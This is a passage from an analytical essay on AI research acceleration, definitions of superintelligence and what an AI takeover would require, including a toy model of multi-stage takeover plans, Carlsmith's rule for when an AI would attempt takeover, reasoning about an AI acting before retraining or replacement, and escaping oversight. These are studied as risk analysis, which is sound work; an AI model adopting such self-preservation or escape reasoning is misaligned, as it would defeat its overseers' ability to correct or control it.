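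Doubling the rate of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra's argument is that better software and more training compute both contribute to capability. If each had accounted for half of the earlier progress, doubling the total without speeding up the growth of compute would require software to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Improving software takes both researchers' labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, as in the square-root formula above, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times.

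Cotra then adjusts for faster research using up the easy ideas faster, and arrives at a speed-up of roughly ten times. It is roughly as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed for everyone else. That is more than a team of ten would provide, since teams waste a lot of effort on coordination. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from using internal models, which is surprisingly close.

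The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Cotra's estimate depends on several rough assumptions, and starting with a factor of 1.4 instead of two would make the final number much smaller. People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* describes a randomized trial by METR in 2025 in which AI slowed experienced software developers down. A more recent trial suggested that AI sped developers up, but problems with its method limit what it can show. AI had improved a great deal by late 2026, so the early result is weak evidence about current models, but it is still a reason not to rely on self-reports alone.

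METR's result surprised Lifland and colleagues, whose forecasting model puts so much weight on taste. They calculated that the result implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for a SAR became February 2027. Adding an estimate that the acceleration had been 1.2-fold in May moved the forecast later, because it ruled out many of the simulations in which AI was improving fastest. They considered several explanations for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

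*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its successors.) This counts against the view that scarce compute is already holding back AI-driven research. It doesn't show that M is greater than β, though, because that condition describes what happens when the supply of chips isn't growing, and Anthropic's supply grew throughout the period.

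A large speed-up also does not show that AI is close to doing research without people. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive, the company would lose 90% of its effective labour by giving up AI. That figure does not measure how much it would lose by giving up its researchers, which could still be everything, as with tractors. In Cotra's terms, METR measured the loss from giving up AI, which is one of the two losses that define parity, but adequacy depends entirely on the loss from giving up researchers.

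Trials in which agents work mostly alone are more useful for that question. In early 2026, Redwood Research gave agents two huge software projects, each of which might have taken people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth, though the code was low quality. On a difficult AI research task, improving something people had already optimized well, they made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a bit over a week. They had trouble finding good ideas, deciding which ones to pursue and judging how long to spend on each. They also wasted time waiting for experiments to finish.

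Ease of checking again seems to explain much of the difference. On the software projects, an agent could write tests, try a change, see what broke and try again, so a bad decision rarely did lasting damage. Some AI research is like this, such as building internal tools or writing a faster version of an exactly specified experiment. But checking the results of most AI research requires an expensive training run or good judgment. Redwood Research therefore expected AI that excelled only at easily checked work to give a moderate speed-up before something else limited companies' progress.

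The same weakness appeared when Redwood Research tried to automate small AI safety projects. Agents could do relatively straightforward work that would have taken a person between a day and a few weeks, but the biggest obstacle was that they made poor choices or mistook bad results for good ones. Redwood Research partly made up for this by having them work much more thoroughly, which meant a lot of extra work of little value. That is practical when the work needs little computing power, but wouldn't suit experiments that each use a large share of a company's chips.

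According to Redwood Research, AI's taste and judgment were quite bad in many areas and were improving much more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent. AI models' weak results on the TASTE benchmark also suggest that their taste is poor. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) needs taste equal to the best human researcher's, which Redwood Research thought was at least several years away at the rate of progress it saw in early 2026.

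Another approach is to list everything that AI researchers do and track how much of it AI can automate. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic has published a chart showing the share of its own R&D tasks at each level of automation over time. Lifland and colleagues extended the trends in that chart and estimated that a SAR would arrive in late 2027.

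The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks such readings of the chart skip several steps. Its highest level, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. Even if it reached 100%, Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but too hard to define to hand over to AI. This has already happened in software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code but still need engineers. These teams release software moderately faster, but it is unclear how much their users benefit.

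Narayanan also warns that individual scientists have become more productive while science has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if researchers who rely on the same few models converge on similar ideas. METR's finding is some evidence against this for AI research, since it concerns how fast the models improved rather than how busy the researchers were. But it mostly covers tasks with clear answers, where a narrowing of ideas would take longest to show up. It also doesn't test Narayanan's point about the work between tasks, because Anthropic's researchers were there to do that work.

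Forecasts of full automation vary. In May 2026, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that there was a more than 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. That spring, Redwood Research put the chance of full automation of AI R&D by the same date at a little under 30%. Forecasters still disagreed after METR's study. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%.

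## Superintelligence: what it means and whether it would be enough for takeover

An intelligence explosion, if one happens, is supposed to end in superintelligence. Bostrom defines this as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field people care about. A chess program doesn't qualify because it far exceeds humans at only one thing. The definition leaves open how large the lead has to be and whether the AI has to outperform individual people or all of them working together. Whether superintelligence would be enough for takeover depends a lot on both.

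### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom describes three forms superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do roughly a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or individual. It is best at jobs that divide into parts, such as designing an aircraft. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than chimpanzees. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually build the other two, so the differences matter most at the start.

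Current AI already has some of the speed and the numbers. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that a copy of an AI system can include its memory as well as its code. A company could therefore let one copy learn a job and then duplicate it as often as needed. But running a model faster or in more copies does not by itself improve the quality of its thinking. A thousand copies of a model with poor research taste have the same poor taste, and they may all make the same mistake.

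### Better than any human, or better than everyone

For some tasks, beating the best human and beating humanity are almost the same. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk is short for existential risk), Katja Grace (2022) imagines a scale of mathematical difficulty on which several people can solve problems at level 9 and nobody can solve one at level 10. The first AI to solve a level 10 problem is only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it has also surpassed all of humanity. On tasks that need an enormous amount of work, however, an AI could be better than each person involved and still be far from able to replace them all.

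Genewein and colleagues therefore define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so at least ten times faster. For 20,000 experts, that means 200,000 years of expert work in a year or less. The definition limits the experts to the technology of 2010 because they could otherwise, in theory, win any contest by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. An AI that only matched human experts in every field would fall between AGI and superintelligence on this scheme.

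The AI Futures Project compares AI with individuals instead, but specifies how large the lead must be. It extends the rule for its superintelligent AI researcher to nearly every kind of mental work, so the AI must lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. If the median professional is at 0 and the best human is at 1, superintelligence is at 3. The definition doesn't require physical work. In its practical version, an AI qualifies if it could do 95% of remote jobs in the United States to that standard, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

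In chess, if a typical grandmaster is rated 2,500 and the best human about 2,850, an AI at 3 would be rated 3,550. The strongest chess programs have ratings around that level, though those ratings come mostly from games against other programs. In noughts and crosses, no AI could reach 3, because most adults can already play perfectly.

Most work has no rating system, so the choice of scale makes a big difference. The project measures ability in standard deviations. Its model assumes that a top AI researcher, about three standard deviations above the median, chooses experiments worth 3.7 times as much as the median researcher's. An AI three times as far above the median would choose experiments worth 3.7³, or about 51, times as much. If the project had instead tripled the top researcher's lead in experiment value, from 2.7 times the median researcher's value to 8.1, the AI's experiments would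 be worth only about nine times as much as the median researcher's. Nobody can check which figure is more realistic, because no human is close to nine standard deviations above the median.

### "Overwhelming superintelligence"

People who worry about takeover often have a stronger idea of superintelligence in mind. Raymond Arnold, who works on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposed the name "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that could outthink all of humanity. Others had started to use "superintelligence" for systems that were merely very good at some coding tasks, and Arnold thought it better to give the stronger idea a clumsy new name than to fight over the old one. Arnold expects that such an AI would probably kill everyone unless its developers got its goals almost exactly right, because it would take any small mismatch with human goals to an extreme.

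In the discussion that followed, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, objected that AI could overwhelm humanity without being superintelligent in this sense, because the outcome also depends on the countermeasures people have in place. Arnold saw this as an advantage of the name, since it suggests that people could stay safe either by not building AI above a certain level or by making civilization more robust. Shlegeris replied that anyone planning defences has to know which kind of AI they are up against. At some level of ability, controlling an AI becomes basically hopeless. An AI well below that level could still pose a substantial risk of takeover, but good defences might stop it.

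Shlegeris also distinguished AI that people cannot control from AI that could build such AI, which Arnold had grouped together. Shlegeris thought a moderately superintelligent AI could very likely build an uncontrollable successor within months or years if it was given, or could steal, enough resources, but found it much less clear that it could do so with very few. If that is right, guarding computer chips could be effective while the most capable AI is still only moderately superintelligent. It would do little against an uncontrollable AI that already had the chips it needed.

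### The argument that superintelligence is enough

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of speakers' arguments on both sides of the AI risk debate, sets out a common version of the argument. In this version, AI quickly passes human level, and people can't control it, negotiate with it or contest what it does, because a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones.

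The argument that superintelligence would be enough for takeover assumes that cognitive ability can be converted into power, that this can happen fast enough, and that no comparable force would oppose the AI. The AI would also have to attempt a takeover, but that is a matter of propensity, and this argument is only about whether the attempt would succeed.

### Does ability convert into power?

Grace thinks that introductions to AI risk mistake the source of human power when they argue, as they often do, that humans rule over other animals because humans are more intelligent, so something smarter would rule over humans. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from another continent. Bob is more powerful because people have shared and saved knowledge for thousands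 of years and have become much better at working together. If Bob were twice as smart as everyone else, he could only buy more of the technology that already exists, and it wouldn't be twice as good.

The same goes for new technology. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, even though John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, worked on it. Grace concludes that people who expect a slightly superhuman AI to invent superior weapons by itself are confusing what one person can do with what a society can do.

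Grace also doubts that intelligence makes much difference between people, since those with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. One could reply that humans are too similar for such comparisons to reveal much about an AI far outside the human range. Grace answers that the human range is often wide. In chess, for example, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, while the gap between amateur play and random moves may be from 400 to 2,800 points.

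But the chess example also supports the opposing view. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 2,000 points lower than their opponent can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. When two players start with equal pieces and nobody else can interfere, a difference in ability within the human range can decide almost every game. Earnings depend on many other things, such as money, contacts and other people's willingness to cooperate. An AI attempting a takeover would probably start in a position more like an employee's than a chess player's, since it would own nothing and many people would distrust it. Its intelligence would matter more if it could turn the situation into a direct contest.

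Grace concedes that AI would probably be better than humans at absorbing existing knowledge and at coordinating, which are the things that made Bob powerful. Grace thinks much then depends on how much thinking the AI systems can do in total. They probably couldn't take over if together they were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilizations.

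The first premise therefore depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. The Manhattan Project is a good objection to the idea that one AI at 3 on the AI Futures Project's scale could outdo a whole society. It is much weaker against the kind of AI that Genewein and colleagues describe, which by definition can do more than tens of thousands of experts. The same AI might meet only the lower standard when run as a few copies but meet the higher one when run as millions.

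### Capability without power

Even an AI that could outthink a whole society might have no way to act on its plans. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the word "intelligence" mixes up capability and power, where power means the ability to change one's environment. An AI that can design a power station but has no money, land or workers to build it has capability without power. They expect people and organizations to keep most of the control. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they predict that a growing share of people's work will be working with AI and controlling it.

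*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that such views underestimate what a superintelligence could do. It could manipulate economic and technical systems, or hack into systems it wasn't authorized to use. It might also become so embedded in power grids and financial networks that people couldn't shut it down without causing widespread disruption.

The hacking reply holds only if the AI can find flaws in the systems it needs, which is plausible for most large networks but not guaranteed for the best-protected ones. The shutdown point doesn't require superintelligence, since banks already can't switch off their core software without serious trouble. But it does require people to install the AI in such places first, and they could decide not to. So the distinction between capability and power is a good reason not to take the first premise for granted. The distinction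 is less reassuring when AI agents can already send messages, write software and rent servers, because they start with some power.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect superintelligence to provide power through technology. They describe it as a way to speed up all future military innovation, and suggest that a country that alone possessed it might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Grace could use the same example, because the Spanish were not more intelligent than the Aztecs. They had steel, horses and local allies, and smallpox killed many of their opponents. Europeans had developed their technology over many centuries, and a superintelligence would have to gain a similar advantage much faster for the comparison to support the argument.

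### Would it happen fast enough?

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) notes that popular claims about superintelligence each combine a view about the direction of AI progress with one about its speed and scale. Someone can accept that AI will far surpass every human and still doubt that it will transform the world soon afterwards.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take roughly that position. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think how fast people and organizations can change will limit the effects. They criticize the idea that superintelligence would be so powerful that bottlenecks wouldn't matter. For example, AI may discover new drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulations and the risk of harming patients.

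A superintelligence would still be limited by how long physical work takes. If a new weapon takes people one year of thinking and two years of building and testing, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster could cut the thinking to less than nine hours, but the building and testing would still take two years. The Manhattan Project involved a lot of physical work, and around 90% of its budget went on building factories and producing nuclear material. There may also be limits to how well any intelligence can do some tasks. Grace points out that AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can, because small errors in the measurements grow so quickly. Genewein and colleagues also warn that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful and might not be able to cure ageing or rearrange matter at will.

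These limits are weaker in a takeover than in medicine. Clinical trials are slow largely because companies obey the law and care about patients, and an AI trying to seize power might do neither. It could also choose a plan that avoided the slow steps, such as taking over existing weapons and factories. Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves want to know whether computer simulations could replace some drug testing. But breaking the rules doesn't speed up physical processes like concrete setting, so a plan that needed new factories would take a long time however clever the AI was.

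A slow plan could still succeed if nobody noticed it, or if those who did notice couldn't agree on what to do. If people saw it coming, a two-year delay would give them time to change passwords, shut down data centres and build better defences. "Fast enough" therefore means faster than defenders can respond, which depends on who they are and what resources they have.

### Who would be on the other side?

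The people facing a superintelligence would have AI of their own. Grace argues that AI should be compared with humans who use the best available tools. An AI that made art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in 2022 who used AI image generators. This weakens even the demanding definition by Genewein and colleagues, because the tens of thousands of experts in it have only 2010 technology. An AI could easily beat that group and still lose to a smaller one with modern AI.

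However, Grace expects AI agents to keep a substantial advantage in strategic situations that change rapidly, where people lose time consulting their tools and making the decisions themselves. A takeover attempt could easily be such a situation. Defenders could let their own AI act without waiting for approval, but that AI might not be on their side, especially if it was a copy of the attacker or had the same training.

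Governments are another possible source of opposition. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival states already have good reason to sabotage any project aiming for dominance through AI. These states could disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or destroy its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. They think it would apply whether a state kept control of its AI or lost it, since rivals would be in danger either way.

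Such sabotage could stop a superintelligence from being built, or stop one that was still confined to a few known buildings. It would be much less useful after copies had spread to computers in many countries, including computers owned by the states that wanted to attack. The threat of sabotage also depends on spies discovering the project in time. They might well notice a huge new data centre, but an AI secretly working against its developers could look like an ordinary commercial product until it acted.

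## Takeover capability: a relation between an AI and the world it faces

Whether an AI is capable of takeover depends partly on what stands in its way, so a test of the AI alone can't settle the question. Rival states, slow factories and alert security staff can all determine whether an attempt works. An AI that had no chance of taking over last year could have a good chance this year with exactly the same weights, because people had connected it to more systems or stopped watching it closely. Human-level AI and superintelligence, by contrast, are defined by comparing AI with people on cognitive tasks, so a tester could in principle check for them without knowing anything about the world's passwords, armies or power grids.

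### Five things called takeover

Writers use "takeover", or terms close to it, for at least five different things:

- A decisive strategic advantage, in the definition that Carlsmith quotes from Bostrom, is a technological or other lead big enough for "complete world domination".
- A major strategic advantage is a lead big enough to cause a global catastrophe. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, introduced the term and counts ten million deaths as a catastrophe.
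- The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent a takeover, even if AI completes it much later.
- Completed control means that AI is firmly in charge and people can't remove it.
- Human extinction means that everyone is dead.

The two advantages describe what an AI could do, so an AI could have either and never use it. They require very different levels of capability. An AI that started a war and lost might kill tens of millions of people without ever having been able to rule the survivors. Anyone who wants to prevent mass death, and not only permanent rule by AI, has to worry about the lower level, which AI would probably reach sooner.

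For someone deciding when to act, the point of no return matters more than the day an AI completes its takeover. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defines this point as the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much, and argues that it could come years before AI holds any political power. In one example, a developer has safely contained a dangerous AI, but nobody knows how to give such a system the right goals, and other developers are about to build their own. In another, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that nobody can get governments to take the risk seriously. In that world, the point of no return would come before any AI was capable of takeover.

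The date of the point of no return depends on what people can do as well as on the AI. A government that could shut down every large data centre within an hour would reach it much later than one that needed a year to pass a law. Kokotajlo also allows that people might lose influence gradually over several years, with no single date marking the loss.

"Loss of control" is just as ambiguous. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that definitions differ on whether people could ever regain control and how capable the AI has to be. Some mention superintelligence, while computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is harder, but still possible, to contain, and a "strict" one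 is permanent and as severe as possible, with extinction as the example. They left human disempowerment out of their analysis, so a permanent takeover that killed nobody has no obvious place on their scale.

### Skills, copies, access and opposition

Sotala points out that people worry about superintelligence because it would, by assumption, have the cognitive abilities needed to take over the world. An AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* calls them "crucial capabilities" and argues that they could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. Sotala also argues that an AI has to be superhuman only in the respects that matter, in reply to critics who sometimes say that superintelligence is a confused idea because intelligence isn't a single quantity.

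This shows that takeover without superintelligence is possible in principle, but it doesn't show how many abilities are crucial. Sotala doesn't offer a complete list, and Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about which combination or level of capabilities AI would need. If an AI had to excel at forty different things to beat competent defenders, there would be little practical difference between being capable of takeover and being superintelligent.

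Access can replace skill. Sotala gives the example of someone who controls a nuclear power's arsenal and could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. An AI that already has an administrator's password doesn't need to be good at breaking in. In an afternoon, and without retraining the model, an electricity company could change which systems its AI can reach and what the AI may do there without approval.

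Stix and colleagues expect competition to push companies and governments to grant more of this access, until society reaches what they call a "state of vulnerability". At that point, AI has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be an AI with the wrong goals or a malfunction. If they are right, giving AI the right goals would not completely remove the danger.

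Takeover capability also depends on how many copies of an AI are running and how well they can work together. Carlsmith therefore suggests counting each running copy as a separate AI. Copies of one model probably share long-term goals, but each could instead value power for itself and treat the others as rivals. People can also make cooperation harder by monitoring what the copies send each other.

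AI systems could defeat people without cooperating. Suppose one company's AI goes rogue and the authorities turn to another company's AI for help, but it also stops obeying, for its own reasons. People then lose the fight because they no longer have their best weapon against the first AI. Carlsmith thinks this kind of failure is more likely when companies train their models in similar ways, because the same mistake may then appear in all of them.

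The last factor is how well the world can defend itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the minimum capabilities an AI would need to undermine human control will rise if oversight and other safeguards improve, and some kinds of AI progress could help improve those safeguards. Sotala similarly argues that the skill an attacker needs to cause a major disaster with biological weapons depends on how good the world's defences are. Carlsmith adds that the world will have changed by the time the first superintelligence arrives. Earlier and somewhat weaker AIs may already have spent a long time fixing security flaws and testing the systems that monitor it.

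The level of capability an AI needs for takeover therefore changes with the world it faces, so forecasting takeover requires forecasting that world as well as AI's abilities. The threshold also falls whenever people connect AI to something important, or get used to false alarms and stop reading alerts.

### A toy model of a takeover plan

As a toy example of how these factors interact, suppose a takeover plan has five necessary stages, and success at one stage doesn't affect the chances at the others. If each stage succeeds with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability p⁵.

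| Chance of success at each stage | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

An AI counts as takeover-capable here if it would have a more than 50% chance of succeeding at a takeover attempt. To reach 50%, it needs about an 87% chance of success at each of five stages. Going from 70% to 90% per stage looks like moderate progress to anyone testing the stages separately, but it makes the whole plan three and a half times as likely to work.

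In this model, uneven capabilities protect people well, because one weak stage makes the whole plan likely to fail. If the AI has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of four stages and a 10% chance at the fifth, the plan succeeds less than 7% of the time. Even perfect performance at the other four would only raise that to 10%, because a plan can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely stage.

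But the protection can disappear suddenly, making the AI takeover-capable without it learning anything. Suppose the weak stage was getting into a certain computer network, and the network's owner then gives the AI an account on it. The plan now has four stages at 90% each, and its chance of success rises from under 7% to 66%.

If a plan has five stages, each with a 90% chance of success, defenders can lower its overall chance from 59% to 33% by cutting any one stage to 50%. The reduction is the same whichever stage they choose, so they can pick the one that is easiest to defend.

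In practice, success at one stage would be correlated with success at the others, which can greatly change the overall chance of takeover. Suppose a plan has five stages, each with an average 50% chance of success, because nobody knows how good the defences are. Half the time they have a deep flaw that gives the AI a 90% chance at every stage, and half the time they are sound and give it 10%. The plan then succeeds about 30% of the time, compared with 3% if the stages were independent. Multiplying the average chances together therefore greatly understates the chance of takeover when all the stages depend on the same thing, such as whether anyone is paying attention.

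The chance of success could also change from stage to stage. If each stage leaves more evidence for defenders to find, the chance might fall from 90% at the first stage to 80%, 70%, 60% and finally 50%, which gives the plan a 15% chance overall. An AI that gained resources at each stage might have the same five chances in the opposite order, and so the same overall chance. But it would fail at the first stage half the time, having done little damage, while the AI that leaves evidence would often get a long way before anyone stopped it.

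The model also assumes that the AI gets one attempt at one plan. Sotala argues that this is the wrong way to think about the risk. A single detailed scenario is easy to criticise because so many things have to go right, but there are many possible scenarios, and only one has to succeed. If each plan has only a 3% chance, 23 independent attempts would give a slightly better than even chance that at least one works. Independence is again doubtful, because copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, and if people noticed a failed attempt, they would shut down or restrict the other copies.

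Nobody knows the real stages or chances. Studies usually test the relevant abilities one at a time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence for eight properties, such as deception and self-preservation, but does not model how they would work together. This is a serious gap because, in the toy model, the same averages for the five stages can produce an overall chance of 3% or 30%.

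### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone that is easier to define than takeover. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first it might fit more copies onto existing chips by making its software more efficient. Eventually it would need more chips, so it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers and build power stations, while repairing the machines it already had.

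Self-sufficiency, like takeover capability, depends on the world as well as the AI. AI might be able to run power plants well and still not be self-sufficient if people had kept that job for themselves and there were too few robots to take it over in time. Cotra considers this dependence a strength of the definition. Cotra expects that once AI can do every job involved in its own production, companies will hand those jobs over within a couple of years, because that would be cheaper and faster.

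An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself, since nobody would be left to keep the power on. An AI that needs to survive to achieve its goals, and understands what it depends on, would therefore have to become self-sufficient first. One that misjudged its dependence on people, or was indifferent to its own survival, could kill everyone before then.

Cotra thinks AI could control the world while people still did important physical work, just as rulers have always depended on people to grow their food. It might even become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needs.

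Arguments about extinction are therefore often irrelevant to takeover, which doesn't require killing everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute best known for its work on national security, argues that wiping out humanity would not be easy for AI. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked. The difficulty of killing everyone is a good reason to doubt sudden extinction but a poor reason to doubt takeover.

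Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not by early 2036. In a debate with Cotra, Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement is about robots. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra suspects they are of little use mainly because their software isn't good enough, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks the bodies are a problem too. Robot hands lack the touch and fine control of human hands, and a robot that needs factory repairs every week isn't worth buying. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years after a good prototype exists to produce the hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots that could replace people.

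Lee's favourite example is Starship, a company whose small robots deliver lunches along pavements. Six years before the debate, the robots seemed to work well, and Lee predicted that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. But Lee says this was partly because profit margins were thin, and demand for AI chips is so strong that a lack of money is less likely to hold back automation in chip production. The need for repairs is a better argument, because more investment doesn't by itself make a motor last longer.

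Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Such an AI might also invent tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological, instead of using humanoid robots. Lee agrees that AI would probably figure something out eventually, but thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop. Cotra's earlier dates therefore depend partly on a disputed assumption about superintelligence, that very intelligent AI could develop new technology quickly.

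For takeover, the number of people AI still needs may matter more than the date when it needs none. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. If that fell to a few thousand, an AI could manage with a small group of coerced or willing people. Lee can imagine AI running a whole society by giving instructions through earpieces to people wearing cameras, a decade or more before robots could do everything. But Lee thinks this would take tens of millions of people, because every mine and telephone pole needs someone there to do the work. Lee hopes they wouldn't put up with it. While AI needs that many people, they can stop it by refusing to work, if they realise what is happening and act together.

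### Being able to succeed and choosing to try

An AI capable of taking over would still have to try, possibly because someone told it to. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that one motivated person with a capable enough system might hand control to it by instructing it to resist interference and ignore later orders. Most discussion concerns an AI that tries without being told to, and Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sorts what this would require into three groups.

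The first group concerns planning. The AI must be able to make plans and choose between them, and it must act according to its plans and stick to one long enough to finish it. Takeover also has to be among the plans it considers. People given an ordinary task, such as fetching a coffee, don't normally consider taking over the world to make sure they succeed.

The second group concerns goals. The AI must favour some outcome in the world over a period long enough for power to be useful. If it only cares about delivering the coffee within five minutes, and takeover takes longer than that, taking over would not help it.

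The third group concerns incentives, which Carlsmith thinks earlier arguments neglected. Even an AI that plans well and has long-term goals will attempt a takeover only if that looks better than its best peaceful option. Carlsmith's comparison can be written as a simple rule. The AI tries if

p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

where p is its estimate of the chance of success, S is how highly it rates success, F is how it rates a failed attempt, and B is how it rates the best peaceful option. These ratings stand for whatever criteria the system uses to choose between plans. S includes a deduction for anything the AI is averse to doing along the way, such as lying or killing. It also depends on which takeover is available. An AI that would rate ruling a prosperous world very highly might see little value in ruling a radioactive one.

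Suppose the AI rates a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. With the 59% plan from the toy model, it would attempt takeover only if it rated its best peaceful option below 59. If that option were ordinary work, rated at 70, the AI would be takeover-capable but wouldn't try. If it rated ordinary work at 2, it would try even with the 3% plan. If it rated failure at −100 instead of 0, the 59% plan would be worth only 18, so any peaceful option rated above 18 would deter it.

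Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk avoids these complications by assuming an AI so powerful that it could take over easily and in many different ways. Its aversion to failure hardly matters, because it would almost never fail. Its aversion to lying or killing matters less too, because it could probably find a route that involved neither. A slight preference for being in charge would be enough to motivate an attempt. For an AI with only one route and a 60% chance of success, every term in the rule matters, and even rough training against deception might be enough to deter it.

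Stronger defences make a takeover attempt less likely to succeed and also give the AI less reason to try. Carlsmith compares this with crime, which societies reduce both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it's wrong. The comparison depends on the AI judging its chances sensibly, because a system that badly overestimated itself would not be deterred by defences it didn't know about.

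### Why a weaker AI might not wait

In the classic scenario, an AI waits to attempt a takeover until it is almost certain to win. An AI that expects its chances to improve has a reason to wait, but it risks losing the opportunity. Further training could change its goals, and its developers could replace it with a newer model, which leading companies now do within months. If an AI has a 33% chance of a successful takeover today and would have a 59% chance next year, it does better to wait only if it has more than about a 56% chance of still being there next year with the same goals. If its chance today is just 3%, it does better to wait even if it has only a 6% chance of lasting the year with its goals intact.

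Rival AIs create a similar pressure. Sotala imagines two systems that could each gain a decisive strategic advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore has a reason to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. A weak AI might also aim for something short of world takeover, such as enough independence to defend itself against a stronger AI's takeover.

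Early attempts may be uncommon, for several reasons. A newer model from the same company might have similar goals, so the older one would lose little by letting the newer one replace it. An AI might find a way to protect its goals during training. It could also bargain openly with people or carry on working, and the rule above favours these options when an attempt is unlikely to succeed. But an AI this weak may judge its position poorly, so some might act too early by mistake.

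An AI that acted early would probably fail, giving people a warning and a chance to study what went wrong. That is more hopeful than a first attempt by an AI that can't lose. But the failed attempt could do extreme harm, because an AI far short of a decisive advantage might still have a major one. Sotala also worries that a disaster killing millions could leave governments less able to cooperate or plan ahead, just when a more capable AI might be preparing its own attempt.

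## Seizing control from outside: numbers, cyberattack and weapons

In the most familiar takeover story, an AI escapes its developer's control, gathers strength elsewhere and then openly opposes humanity. According to Bengio and colleagues, the AI would need to be able to hide from oversight, carry out plans alone in complicated surroundings, and defeat attempts to regain control. Human fugitives have done all of this, so it doesn't obviously require superhuman ability. It is less clear how an AI that started with no money, no legal standing and very few computers could go from hiding to taking control.

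### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

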